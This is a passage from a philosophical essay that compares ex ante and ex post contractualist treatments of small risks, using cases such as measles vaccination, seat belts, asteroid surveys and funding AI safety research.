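The table shows how much each policy lowers an average person's risk of death. The lifetime figures apply only if the policy stays in place for that person's whole life.

| Policy | Per year | Over a lifetime | Uncertainty | Type of risk |
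|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccination in India, compared with none | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 57 to 1 in 88; models for poorer countries as a group give about 1 in 150 | Mostly independent |
| Seat belts in Massachusetts | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 550 | Perhaps two or three times higher or lower | Independent |
| Federal speed limit in the US | 1 in 223,000 | 1 in 3,100 | Rests on a single estimate of deaths | Independent |
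| Measles vaccination in the US, compared with none | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 330 to 1 in 10,000 | Mostly independent |
| Surveys for asteroids over 1 km | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 34,000 | Up to ten times higher, or much lower, depending on how many would die | Correlated worldwide |
| 5% more measles vaccination in the US | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 47,000 | Rests on a single simulation | Mostly independent |
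| One reactor requirement, for neighbours | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 280,000 | Based on assumptions; could be 100 times lower | Correlated locally |
| Preventing all extinction-sized impacts | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 million | Based on one expert's judgement | Everyone or no one |
| Surveys for city-sized asteroids | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 2.7 million | Probably too high, perhaps by 100 times | Correlated locally |

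The largest lifetime risk reduction in the table is almost 40,000 times the smallest. Vaccinating a child in India against measles and wearing a seat belt for life each lower a person's risk far more than Curran's engineering project does for a resident below the volcano. The speed limit and measles vaccination in the United States are between her volcano case and Chancy Treatment, where each person's risk falls by 1 in 20,000. Surveys for city-sized asteroids lower each person's risk by even less than Arthur's donation to AI security research, which lowers each citizen's risk by 1 in 2 million.

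Listing vaccination and asteroid detection together as policies that bring each person only a tiny gain therefore groups very different things. The difference matters a good deal for partial aggregation, because a 1-in-70 chance of death might be relevant to a claim against certain death when a 1-in-2.7-million chance is not. It matters much less for the strict ban, since even the Indian child's claim is only a seventieth as strong as a dying patient's. A reductio against the strict ban therefore needs only the premise that each person gains much less from the policy than the patient would from treatment, even if that gain isn't tiny.

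### One trip or a whole lifetime?

These comparisons depend on what we count as the policy. Fastening a seat belt for one trip lowers a person's risk by 1 in 39 million, about a twentieth of what each citizen gains from Arthur's donation. Fastening it on every trip for 71 years lowers the risk by 1 in 550. The belt works equally well in both calculations, but the second includes 71,000 trips. Road safety can therefore look trivial or important depending on whether we count one trip or a lifetime of them.

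Vaccination's effect on one person's risk depends on whether we assess a campaign that reaches a few more families, the measles vaccine as a whole, or every vaccine a child receives. ASCP's *Research Suggests Routine Childhood Vaccinations Prevented Approximately 508M Illnesses 32M Hospitalizations* (2024) reports that routine vaccines prevented 1,129,000 deaths among about 117 million American children born between 1994 and 2023. That is one death prevented for every 104 children, although the measles vaccine alone may account for only 1 in 8,000. The gain is large in 98 poorer countries, where vaccines against ten diseases will prevent deaths equal to 4.1 per cent of the births in 2019, or about 1 in 24.

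The size of the benefit per person also depends on whom we include. The reactor requirement lowers the risk for people living near the plant and does almost nothing for people on the other side of the country. If 300,000 people live nearby in a country of 300 million, averaging over everyone makes the benefit look a thousand times smaller. On an anti-aggregative view, that average would be misleading, because claims belong to particular people and the neighbours' claims are stronger than anyone else's. A national average would also be misleading for an unvaccinated child in a town with a measles outbreak, whose risk is far higher than the average American's.

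Percentages can also mislead when they give only the relative reduction, which is a share of the original risk. Thorstad distinguishes this from the absolute reduction, which is the number of percentage points by which the risk falls. Seat belts and surveys for city-sized asteroids each remove about half of the risk they deal with, but the absolute reduction for one person is about 5,000 times as large from a lifetime of wearing a seat belt. The strength of an ex ante claim depends on the absolute reduction.

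Thorstad also warns against carelessly switching between the risk in one period and the total risk over many. In his example, even a tiny increase in humanity's chance of surviving a billion years would require an enormous reduction in the risk of extinction in each century. A reduction in risk can therefore look small because the period chosen is very long, just as the benefit of a seat belt looks small over a very short period.

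Whether to judge precautions one at a time or as a programme is a moral question that arithmetic can't settle, but we should use the same approach for every policy we compare. If we count the benefit of seat belts over a lifetime of driving, we should count the benefit of asteroid surveys over the whole programme rather than a single night. Even then, the benefit to each person can be small. On the assumptions above, decades of searching for asteroids over 1 kilometre wide have given each of us about a 1 in 34,000 chance of being saved by the search.

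## Are the policies justified if each person's own prospects improve?

A small benefit can be worth having if it costs little. If crash barriers, vaccines and asteroid surveys are each worth their price to every person who pays for them, a government can justify them to each person separately, without adding up benefits across people. This ex ante defence of ordinary safety policy is a natural reply for someone with an anti-aggregative view, and it often works as long as the money has no competing use.

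### Three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick developed this defence most fully. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, when we can produce only one kind of vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, combines Frick's cases into a choice among three:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
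- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The risks are independent.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom we can already identify by their genes.

Suppose first that only one child, Ann, has the virus, and we care only about what is best for her. Rüger values life in full health at 10, life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann a life worth 8. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 9.99, so we should choose it, even if a paralysed leg made her life only 1 per cent worse.

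Frick then points out that Vaccine 2 is the best choice for each of the million children, not just Ann. About a thousand children will die, but we will have done what was best for each of them, given what we knew. Rüger calls the underlying rule the ex ante Pareto principle: if one option has higher expected utility for every person than any other option, we should choose it.

Vaccine 3 is different because we know which children it won't work for. The table shows what the children stand to gain in each choice between two vaccines.

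| Choice | What each child stands to gain | Ex ante verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | All gain 1.99 from vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | The 1,000 gain 8 from vaccine 1; the others gain 2 from vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | The 1,000 gain 9.99 from vaccine 2; the others gain 0.01 from vaccine 3 | Vaccine 2 |

A utilitarian would be indifferent between vaccines 2 and 3, since each leads to about a thousand deaths, and would prefer either to vaccine 1. The ex ante view ranks vaccine 3 last. This difference partly answers Fried's charge that judging policies by people's prospects amounts to aggregation, because the two methods can disagree when we know who will lose, even though they agree when everyone faces the same odds.

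Vaccine 2 looks much worse if we measure claims ex post. Some child will almost certainly die, and that child's claim against vaccine 2 is stronger than any child's claim against a paralysed leg. We would therefore have to accept a million paralysed legs to avoid that death, which is a version of Fried's gridlock charge.

### Acting on what we can know

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, defends the ex ante method on more general grounds. Much like Fried, he thinks that judging policies by their outcomes forbids too much, while judging them by people's prospects may amount to cost-benefit analysis. He thinks contractualists can solve only the second problem.

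James argues that moral principles are for governing our own conduct, and that we can only act on the information we have. On the ex post reading, whether someone acted rightly can depend on facts she could not have known. So if a child runs into the road in front of one of two equally careful drivers, that driver might act wrongly while the other acts rightly. He says that an ex ante contractualist must firmly deny that luck can make this kind of difference.

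On James's account, an agent can still have wronged the person who gets hurt, provided the agent was in a position to know that someone in that situation was likely to get hurt. He also thinks that what we should take into account depends on our role. A regulator who can see thousands of trips to the shop may have to consider the risk of killing someone, even though that risk may be too small for a driver to consider on a single trip.

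James avoids reducing contractualism to cost-benefit analysis by adding a condition. Besides improving people's prospects in general, a policy must leave each person without a reasonable complaint against the particular risks they bear.

In 1998 Scanlon rejected the ex ante method and measured claims ex post instead. Suikkanen explains why with a rule under which the authorities pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. The rule seems monstrous, even though the research might benefit everyone so much that the rule improves each person's prospects.

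Scanlon later changed his mind. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he discusses an example of Voorhoeve's that seemed to pose a problem for his own theory of responsibility, and argues that the problem comes from how contractualism takes risk into account. Rüger reports that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article with changing his view. So two of the leading contractualist treatments of risk now support the ex ante method, though Scanlon's original worry about forced experiments still needs an answer.

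### A hundred-dollar tax

The defence works for taxes as well as vaccines. Officials assess safety measures using a value per statistical life, which is based on what people will pay, or what extra wages they will accept, for small changes in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation set this value at $13.7 million for 2024, which means an average person would pay about $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying.

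Suppose a road programme costs each resident $100 in tax and cuts each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Each resident gets $137 worth of safety for $100, a gain of $37. The calculation includes only one person's costs and benefits, so the result is the same in a town of 1,000 people, where the programme will probably save nobody, and in a country of 100 million, where it will save about 1,000. The result also doesn't depend on whether the deaths would happen one at a time or all at once.

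But $137 is an average. A poor resident might be willing to pay only $60 for the same safety, so the programme would leave her $40 worse off. The government could charge her less, but unequal risks are harder to deal with. Frick breaks vaccine 2 down into gambles with the same odds for everyone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines routine activities that we can't break down this way.

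A resident who never goes near a road, for instance, pays $100 for nothing. If a dollar matters equally to everyone, her loss of $100 is greater than anyone else's gain of $37, so under pairwise comparison she alone could block the programme, however many people it would help. Excusing her from the tax would solve this, but a government can't do that for every person and every measure. In practice, then, the ex ante defence works best for a large package of measures in which everyone gains from at least one of them.

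### Measures that do little for anyone

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that slightly reducing the risk of a whole population often saves more lives than greatly reducing the risk of the few people in most danger. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, explains this with a bell curve. A few people have a very high level of some risk factor and sit at the far right, but most are near the middle. Because so many people are in the middle, more of the deaths can come from there, even though each person's risk is low. Lowering everyone's level of the risk factor a little, which moves the whole curve to the left, can therefore prevent many deaths.

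Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can do a lot for a population but little for any one person in it. It is easy to agree with Rose and then forget his point. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's approach and afterwards complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why anyone would bother with people like his friend instead of boy racers.

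The ex ante view does not conflict with these policies so long as each person gains something. In one of Kelleher's examples, everyone in a population of 300 million gets a 1-in-10-million reduction in their risk of death, which is about the risk an average American accepts on a car trip. This saves 30 lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the reduction is worth $1.37 to each person, so everyone has reason to want it if it costs them a dollar.

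A harder case is what Stephen John calls an absolute prevention paradox, where a measure saves someone but is in nobody's interest beforehand. In Curran's example, Side Effects, a pill nauseates a million people to save one of them. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $13.70 to each person, so if they would all pay more than that to avoid the nausea, they would all refuse the pill. Ex post, though, one person has a claim against death and the others have only claims against nausea, so someone who refuses to add up the nausea must hand out the pill.

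This is less damaging to the ex ante view than it looks. If the pill lowers each person's expected well-being, it also lowers the total, so a utilitarian would withhold it too. Governments routinely reject safety measures that burden people more than they benefit them. It is still troubling that one particular person will die who could have lived with only an upset stomach. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) concludes that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many cases of prevention, but that making it fit all of them may be impossible.

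### The same money for one patient

So far the only alternative to the road programme has been to let people keep their $100. Now suppose the programme covers ten million residents, so its budget is $1 billion, and the same money could instead pay for a treatment without which one patient will certainly die. The residents pay the tax either way. If the money goes to the patient, each resident loses a 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk, which gives them a claim of 0.00001, compared with the patient's claim of 1.

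Under pairwise comparison, the patient must get the money. The table shows what happens as the programme grows, assuming the patient's treatment always costs as much as the whole programme.

| Residents | Budget | Lives the road programme saves on average | Strength of the patient's claim, relative to each resident's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 million | 0.1 | 100,000 times |
| 10 million | $1 billion | 100 | 100,000 times |
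| 300 million | $30 billion | 3,000 | 100,000 times |

The last column never changes, because it compares the patient with one resident at a time. The residents also can't avoid the patient's claim by cancelling the programme and keeping their money. At the official value, $100 is worth as much to each of them as avoiding a 1-in-137,000 risk of death, so their claims to keep it are even weaker than their claims to safer roads. The programme is in everyone's interest only when compared with having no programme, because the patient would be better off with the treatment.

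Frick accepts this kind of verdict, at least when the numbers are small. In his case Miners, Jones is trapped in a mineshaft and will die unless we pay for a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save two of them on average. Frick starts by imagining that only one of those miners, Bob, would benefit. We should rescue Jones from certain death rather than lower Bob's risk by two percentage points. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob, so if we can't add their claims together, the other 99 make no difference and we should still rescue Jones.

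If there are a thousand other miners, the safety work would save twenty people on average, and even Frick thinks that rescuing Jones instead "goes too far". He avoids this conclusion by appealing to moral reasons from outside contractualism.

Rüger thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, because small chances of death differ from small pains, just as the risks to the 200 people in Amy's case differed from missed football. The difference is that somebody in the mine may well die, and this becomes more likely the more people work there.

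Kelleher has an example that I find hard to answer on Frick's behalf.

Kelleher considers a case in which two automated firing squads are about to shoot and we have time to stop only one. The first will shoot its only prisoner. The second will shoot one of its thousand prisoners, chosen at random. The lone prisoner's ex ante claim is a thousand times as strong as any of the others'. Kelleher agrees that it is stronger, but sees no moral reason to stop the first squad rather than the second. He concludes that pairwise comparison is the wrong way to decide between risks of death, though he admits that he isn't sure how much he can rely on his intuition.

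### Does it matter whether we know who will die?

Frick's view also gives different answers depending on what we know about the victim. Rüger illustrates this with a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. We must tell him either to shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or to shoot at the other 25, leaving each of those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. If we refuse to choose, everyone dies. Rüger rates life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10.

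If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, she stands to lose 10 and each of the others stands to lose 0.5, so we must spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that for all anyone knows, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected 9.62, and shooting at the others gives each 9.52. Killing the person in the ordinary box is now in everyone's interest ex ante, and on Frick's view we should do it.

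The result depends on the number of hostages, since the calculation favours sparing the person in the ordinary box when there are 20 and killing them when there are 22, although nobody's injury is any worse. Rüger says this is the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating", because more hostages means a smaller chance of death for each, and each can take that into account on their own behalf. This reply is partly right, because the hostages would all vote for the shot, but one of them would be voting for their own death and would do so only because they couldn't see through the glass.

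Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a version of the ex ante view that avoids this. He distinguishes cases where we don't know who will die from cases where who will die is still a matter of chance. In one of his examples, taken from Michael Otsuka, the government can avert a disaster by releasing a hazard over Florida, where one man will lose his leg, or over California, where it will kill the one resident out of forty million who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that resident is, but they are already a particular person who would be certain to die, so Steuwer gives them a claim at full strength and would release the hazard over Florida. If a truly random roulette wheel were going to pick the victim instead, no particular person would yet be certain to die. Each Californian's claim would then be discounted to reflect a one-in-forty-million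 chance of death, and Steuwer would release the hazard over California.

Steuwer's reason is that contractualism is about whether we could justify an act to someone, which doesn't depend on knowing their name. This gives a plausible answer in the glass boxes case, but it could count against worthwhile public health policies. If a vaccine's rare fatal reactions depend on genes that some recipients already have, those recipients have full-strength claims against it, and the gridlock charge applies again. Steuwer's view also seems to favour screening people for tumours they already have over building crash barriers for people whose accidents are still a matter of chance. Rüger doubts that there are any objective chances of the kind this distinction needs.

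### Rules that everyone would welcome in advance

Frick answers the problem of forced experiments with what he calls the decomposition test. Under this test, when a policy has several stages, we must be able to justify each action to each person at the time someone performs it. It isn't enough that the whole policy was in everyone's interest at the start.

A lottery for medical experiments may improve everyone's prospects before the draw. After the draw, a doctor has to strap down Helen, whose number came up. She now faces a severe and certain harm, while everyone else has only a slightly better chance of a cure, so the doctor can't justify the experiment to her and the policy fails. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody knows at the time of the injections which children it will fail to protect. James suggests that the issue with the experiments is how much our interest in controlling our own bodies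 weighs against saving lives, rather than how likely each of us is to be chosen.

The decomposition test rules out an otherwise attractive argument for funding the road programme rather than treating the patient. Suppose that each year one of the ten million residents will develop the disease that costs a billion dollars to treat, and that nobody yet knows who. A rule of always treating the patient gives each resident a 1-in-10-million chance of being saved that year. A rule of always funding the roads gives each of them a 1-in-100,000 chance. In advance, everyone should prefer the second rule, because it makes them a hundred times more likely to be saved. But an official will eventually have to turn the patient away, and by then the patient has by far the strongest claim. If turning someone away counts as an action that we must justify separately, the rule fails for the same reason as the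 lottery.

A defender could limit the test to stages at which we harm someone. The doctor harms Helen, while the official merely leaves the patient untreated. The rule in favour of roads would then pass, but so would a rule in favour of AI research. In Curran's case of Arthur's donation, there are ten patients and 100 million citizens. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a patient would have about a 1-in-10-million chance of being saved by the treatment and a 1-in-2-million chance of being saved by the research. So in advance, everyone would prefer the rule that funds the research.

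### How much should concentrated risk count?

Even people who accept some aggregation may think the degree of danger to one person matters. According to Żuradzki's *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* (2026), Norman Daniels and Seth Lazar think that the concentration of risk on one person should at most break ties between options that save the same number of lives. Stephen John, Frick, Otsuka and H. Orri Stefánsson think it can be decisive, for different reasons. The tie-breaking view is awkward for anyone who thinks in terms of claims. Kelleher asks why a patient's claim should defeat everyone else's when one statistical life is at stake but not when five are.

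Żuradzki sets out a more precise alternative without endorsing it. We could treat a chance of survival as a good that matters more to people who have less of it, just as an extra dollar matters more to the poor. He illustrates this by taking the square root of each person's chance of survival and adding up the results. If we apply this to the road programme, raising the patient's chance from 0 to 1 counts as 1. Raising a healthy resident's chance by 1 in 100,000 counts as about 0.000005, half as much as it would without the square root. So saving the patient is worth about two statistical lives, and the road programme has the higher total once it covers more than 200,000 people.

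This is a sensible compromise, but it openly adds up different people's gains. It also depends on how we divide people into groups. Żuradzki compares a million people aged 55 to 64 with a million aged 65 to 74 in a pandemic, where vaccinating the younger group would prevent 2,505 deaths and vaccinating the older group 2,500. Applying the square root to everyone's risk puts the younger group first, but applying it only to those who will catch the virus puts the older group first, because infection is more dangerous for them. The strict ex ante view has a similar difficulty, since it also requires knowing which figure is a person's real risk.

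A critic of AI catastrophe prevention could use a weighting like this to accept some precautions and reject others. The engineering project below Curran's volcano saves 5,000 lives on average but loses one patient. Arthur's donation saves five people for each patient who goes untreated. Someone who thought an identified life worth 100 statistical lives would protect the city and treat Arthur's patients. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has given up the ban on aggregation and must reject any health policy that saves fewer than 100 people for each patient it leaves to die. They would also approve of AI research that saved enough lives.

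### Applying the same test to AI research

A strict ex ante view lacks this flexibility because it bases each person's claim only on how much that person stands to gain or lose. The strength of the claim doesn't depend on whether the danger comes from a volcano, a virus or a machine, or on how many other people would die at the same time.

Arthur's donation lowers each citizen's risk of death by 1 in 2 million, which is worth $6.85 at the Department of Transportation's figure. If the government taxed each citizen $5 to pay for the same research, each would receive a benefit worth more than the tax, as with the road programme. If the money could instead treat someone who would otherwise die, the research loses that comparison, but so do the road programme and the volcano project. A critic who compares the road programme with no programme, but compares AI research with treating a dying patient,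 applies different tests to the two.

The critic can still argue that AI research does much less for each person than Arthur's donation. If it lowered the risk by only 1 in 2 billion, it would be worth less than a cent to each citizen, and a $5 tax would be a very bad bargain. But that objection is about how well the research works, and it would apply equally to an asteroid survey that did as little for each person at the same price.

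## Are the policies justified by the people who will almost certainly be saved?

If a country builds enough crash barriers, some people will be alive next year who would otherwise have died. Nobody can name them, but each has as much at stake as a patient who will die without treatment. The ex post method lets us count their claims at nearly full strength, as long as the risks are independent and the barriers will almost certainly save somebody. Someone with an anti-aggregative view can then justify the barriers to the patient without adding up millions of tiny risks.

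### Ten people nobody can name

Suppose a safety measure removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people, and the risks are independent. On average it saves ten lives. Without it, each person has a 0.99999 chance of surviving the danger, so the chance that all of them survive is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 0.000045. The measure therefore has a 99.995 per cent chance of saving at least one person.

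To turn this into claims, Steuwer suggests ranking everyone from worst off to best off in each possible outcome. Those who die come first, with ties among them broken by some further rule, such as alphabetical order. "The first person on the list" then refers to different people in different outcomes, but we can still calculate the chance that whoever comes first will die. That chance is the strength of the claim, as it was for the five people with separate risks in Dose Distribution.

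| Place on the list | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.99995 |
| 2nd | 0.9995 |
| 3rd | 0.997 |
| 5th | 0.97 |
| 8th | 0.78 |
| 10th | 0.54 |
| 15th | 0.08 |
| 20th | 0.003 |

Nobody in this group has a claim stronger than 0.00001 ex ante, but ex post the first few have claims almost as strong as that of a patient who will certainly die without treatment.

They are not quite as strong, though. If the patient's treatment is certain to work, the patient's claim is 1, and a strict pairwise comparison still favours the patient by about 1 part in 22,000. Letting that margin decide would repeat the mistake of sparing one person a hundred years of agony while a million people each suffer a hundred years less a day. So a defender of the policy should treat nearly equal claims as equal and let numbers break the tie. The claim of the first person on the list then balances the patient's,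 and nothing balances the second person's. In practice the defender may not need this step, because most treatments fail more often than once in 22,000 attempts, and the first person then has a stronger claim than the patient.

Population size now matters, as it didn't under the ex ante method. If a road programme removes a 1-in-100,000 risk from each resident, the strongest ex post claim in its favour is 0.095 in a town of 10,000 people and 0.63 in a city of 100,000. This seems sensible, since on average the programme saves a tenth of a life in the town and one life in the city.

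Measures that reduce a risk without removing it complicate this argument. Suppose each of the million people starts with a 2-in-100,000 risk of death and the measure halves it, so that about ten people die instead of twenty. Curran discounts each claim by how much the measure changes the chance of the harm. The first person on the list now has almost no claim, because somebody will almost certainly die either way. The strongest claim belongs to the fifteenth person, at about 0.81. A patient whose treatment worked nine times out of ten would therefore win a pairwise comparison with anyone on the list, even though the measure saves ten people on average.

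We can avoid this by listing the people the measure would save instead of the people who would die without it. The first person on that list has a claim of 0.99995 again. It is a little worrying that the answer depends on how we describe the people, but the difference nearly disappears for large programmes. The old federal speed limit would have prevented about 1,250 of roughly 42,000 American road deaths a year. If those deaths are independent, the strongest claim is above 0.99 on either list.

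### The pill for 100 million people

In Curran's Chancy Treatment, where we can either give a pill to 100 million people or treat one patient, the patient's ex ante claim is 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. The ex post method reverses this result.

If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill. The number could easily be 4,900 or 5,100, but is extremely unlikely to be below 4,600. Curran gives the patient's treatment a 99.999 per cent chance of success, so the patient has a claim of 0.99999. About 4,700 of the people the pill would save have stronger claims. Even someone who compares claims only one against one can hand out the pill, because the first person it would save has a stronger claim than the patient.

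Ordinary vaccination and road safety are justified for the same reason, since the extra measles vaccination and the speed limit would each save thousands of Americans over the years. Outbreaks and multiple-death crashes make these totals less predictable than 5,000 separate cases of disease, but each policy will almost certainly save somebody. Curran accepts that contractualism at least permits us to save the greater number in such cases. She denies only that the argument extends to catastrophes, in which either everyone dies or no one does.

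### The same calculation for air travel

But we can also list the people whom a useful activity will kill or injure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* gives the example of ten million people who, like the Amish farmer Jeb, live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling debris during their lifetime. That is ten injuries on average, so the chance of at least one is again 99.995 per cent. In this version Jeb loses an arm, and hardly any passenger would lose as much from a ban on flying.

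Fried's flu vaccine has the same problem, and Steuwer gives a similar case. A disease will make all forty million Californians limp for two months, and the vaccine that would prevent this has a 1-in-4-million chance of killing each recipient. An American is more than 22 times as likely to ever be struck by lightning as to be killed by this vaccine. Yet vaccinating everyone will kill ten Californians on average. The first of them to die has a claim against a 0.99995 probability of death, while everyone else has only a claim against a limp.

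So the reasoning that answers the spending charge brings back the gridlock charge. The patient merely goes untreated, while a plane or a vaccine actively harms someone. This difference strengthens Jeb's claim against the planes, because most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them.

Rüger concludes that contractualists should adopt "a suitably amended ex post approach". It is hard to find an amendment that permits flying and vaccination without giving up the claims of the people whom safety policies save.

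### Can the ex post view let people fly?

The discount that permitted flights over Curran's remote island is not enough to permit flights over ten million people. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka argues that a harm should be discounted according to the chance that someone will suffer it, rather than the chance that any particular person will. With that many people under flight paths, the chance that someone will be harmed is nearly 1, so the harm is barely discounted.

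Otsuka's rule also makes the answer depend on who makes the decision. In Steuwer's Water case, every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities add a chemical to the groundwater. The chemical gives each of the forty million residents an independent 1-in-40-million chance of dying. The chance of at least one death across the state is 63 per cent, so the claim against death is weighted at 0.63, which makes it far stronger than a claim to keep a little finger. But Santa Barbara County has only about 450,000 residents and its own water system, and the chance of a death there is only slightly over 1 per cent. If that is low enough for the claim to keep a finger to be stronger, the county may add the chemical. If every county is that small, or leaves the decision to smaller local authorities, they may all add it, although the state is not permitted to do the same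 thing. Steuwer asks who would be wronged if the state added the chemical, given that the counties wrong nobody by adding it.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* proposes a test for when a harm is likely enough to count in full. It calls a harm foreseeable when each of n people has roughly a one-in-n chance of suffering it, and treats this as equivalent to near certainty that someone will. But when each person has a one-in-n risk, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63 per cent, as in Water. Each person's risk would have to be about three times as high for that chance to reach 95 per cent. Raising the threshold would correct this, but large-scale aviation would be above it either way.

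Another reply, which Suikkanen credits to Sune Holm among others, is that useful activities save people as well as kill them. If more people would die with planes banned than with planes allowed, there are equally strong claims on both sides, and we can choose the option that saves more people. If, for example, we expect speeding ambulances to run over one person, but two patients to die when ambulances obey the traffic rules, the second patient's claim breaks the tie in favour of speeding.

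This argument works well for ambulances but less well for holidays. An ambulance should not run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold, and by the same reasoning a ban on flying could exempt planes that carry organs for transplant. To justify other flights this way, we would have to show that they also prevent deaths, perhaps by making countries richer. That may be true, but whether a beach holiday is permissible would then depend on an economic estimate.

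Compensation is a more direct way to answer Jeb. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of his arm. If the airlines pay that to everyone they injure, nobody under the flight paths still has a strong claim, and the passengers' interest in flying can take priority. Compensating ten injured people would cost $5 million, or 50 cents for each person at risk.

The ex post view explains particularly well why Jeb should get the money after the accident. Before the accident, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents to a risk-neutral person, who would therefore rather have a dollar than the insurance. But it would be callous to remind Jeb of his dollar when he has just lost his arm.

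But payment can't make up for death, and the most important risks of traffic and vaccines are deaths. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* accepts that perhaps we should not route planes over people's homes, or propose speed rules that are almost certain to kill someone. This will not reassure readers who found the reductio convincing because the objections would condemn ordinary road policy.

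### Counting the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen's more ambitious amendment keeps the ex post method but lets people complain about risks they were exposed to, even if the harm never occurred. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it does fire, Smith has two complaints, one about the risk and one about being shot. Suikkanen allows these to be added together because they belong to the same person.

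Adding a person's complaint about risk to their complaint about harm can change which policy is justified. One example is a choice between saving one person from death and saving a large group from paralysis. A general rule of saving the one exposes people to a high risk of paralysis, while a rule of saving the many exposes them to a much smaller risk of death. Suikkanen argues that a paralysed person's complaint about the paralysis and the high risk can together outweigh the dead person's complaint about death and the low risk.

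Suikkanen applies the same idea to Frick's choice between rescuing a trapped miner and making the mine safer. The trapped miner can object to dying and also to being abandoned by people who had implicitly promised to help. If the safety work would save only two others, these objections are enough to favour the rescue. If it would save 20,000, each person who would die without it can also object that a rule of always paying for rescues exposed them to serious danger all their lives. Suikkanen thinks this combined complaint can outweigh the trapped miner's. These answers are attractive to anyone who wants both to rescue people and to fund safety programmes.

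But the amendment has trouble with the vaccine against limping, which it permits only if a limping person's two complaints outweigh those of someone the vaccine kills. The limp itself is trivial next to death, so nearly all the weight must come from the complaint about having been certain to limp. A one-in-six risk of death is surely worse than the certainty of a two-month limp, so Smith's complaint about the roulette must be at least nearly as strong as a complaint about being killed. Yet Suikkanen himself suggests that it may be much weaker.

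He could reply that such vaccines are wrong. His view allows this because he doesn't fix how much weight risks should get, and he points out that some version of it will match whatever answers we think are right about cases of this kind. That protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means we can't use it to find out which policies are justified, since we have to decide that before we can choose the weights.

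### A comet, a wheel and forty million guns

The choice between a leg in Florida and a life in California belongs to a series of cases that Otsuka devised. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people in the American Midwest, and every way of stopping it has a side effect. One costs Bob Johnson, the man in Florida, his leg. The others endanger the forty million Californians. Besides the predisposition and the roulette wheel, Otsuka has a third version, and Steuwer adds a fourth:

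- In Dust, the victim is the one Californian with the genetic predisposition.
- In Wheel, the roulette wheel picks the victim.
- In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a 1-in-40-million chance of firing.
- In Gas, there is a 1-in-40-million chance that a gas turns toxic and kills all of them.

Each option kills one Californian on average, and Wheel, Guns and Gas all give everyone the same 1-in-40-million risk, but the ranked claims are very different.

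| Case | 1st claim | 2nd claim | 3rd claim | Deaths on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guns | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Gas | 0.000000025 | 0.000000025 | 0.000000025 | 1 |

Otsuka thinks that Bob should lose his leg in Wheel as well as in Dust. Steuwer, who would spin the wheel instead, points out that if the government takes Bob's leg, the wheel never spins, so Bob's question about whose life he saved will never have an answer. Steuwer adds that no Californian would have been allowed to avoid such a small risk at the cost of Bob's leg. So the victim can't complain that the government didn't take Bob's leg to spare them that risk.

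This is a serious argument, but Otsuka denies that it matters whether there is any fact about who would have died. The road programme suggests that he is right. If we treat the patient and leave the roads as they are, people will die on them, and their families will know who they were. Their deaths are not less important just because it was still undetermined who would die when we made the decision.

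Still, the intuition behind Wheel is hard to reconcile with the intuition that the vaccine is permissible. Suppose the wheel kills ten Californians instead of one. Many people would then certainly take Bob's leg to prevent the deaths. They would also let the vaccine kill ten people to spare forty million a limp. But an opponent of aggregation would save Bob's leg rather than prevent forty million limps. Anyone who makes all three choices prefers ten deaths to the limps, the limps to the lost leg, and the lost leg to the ten deaths, so their preferences are circular.

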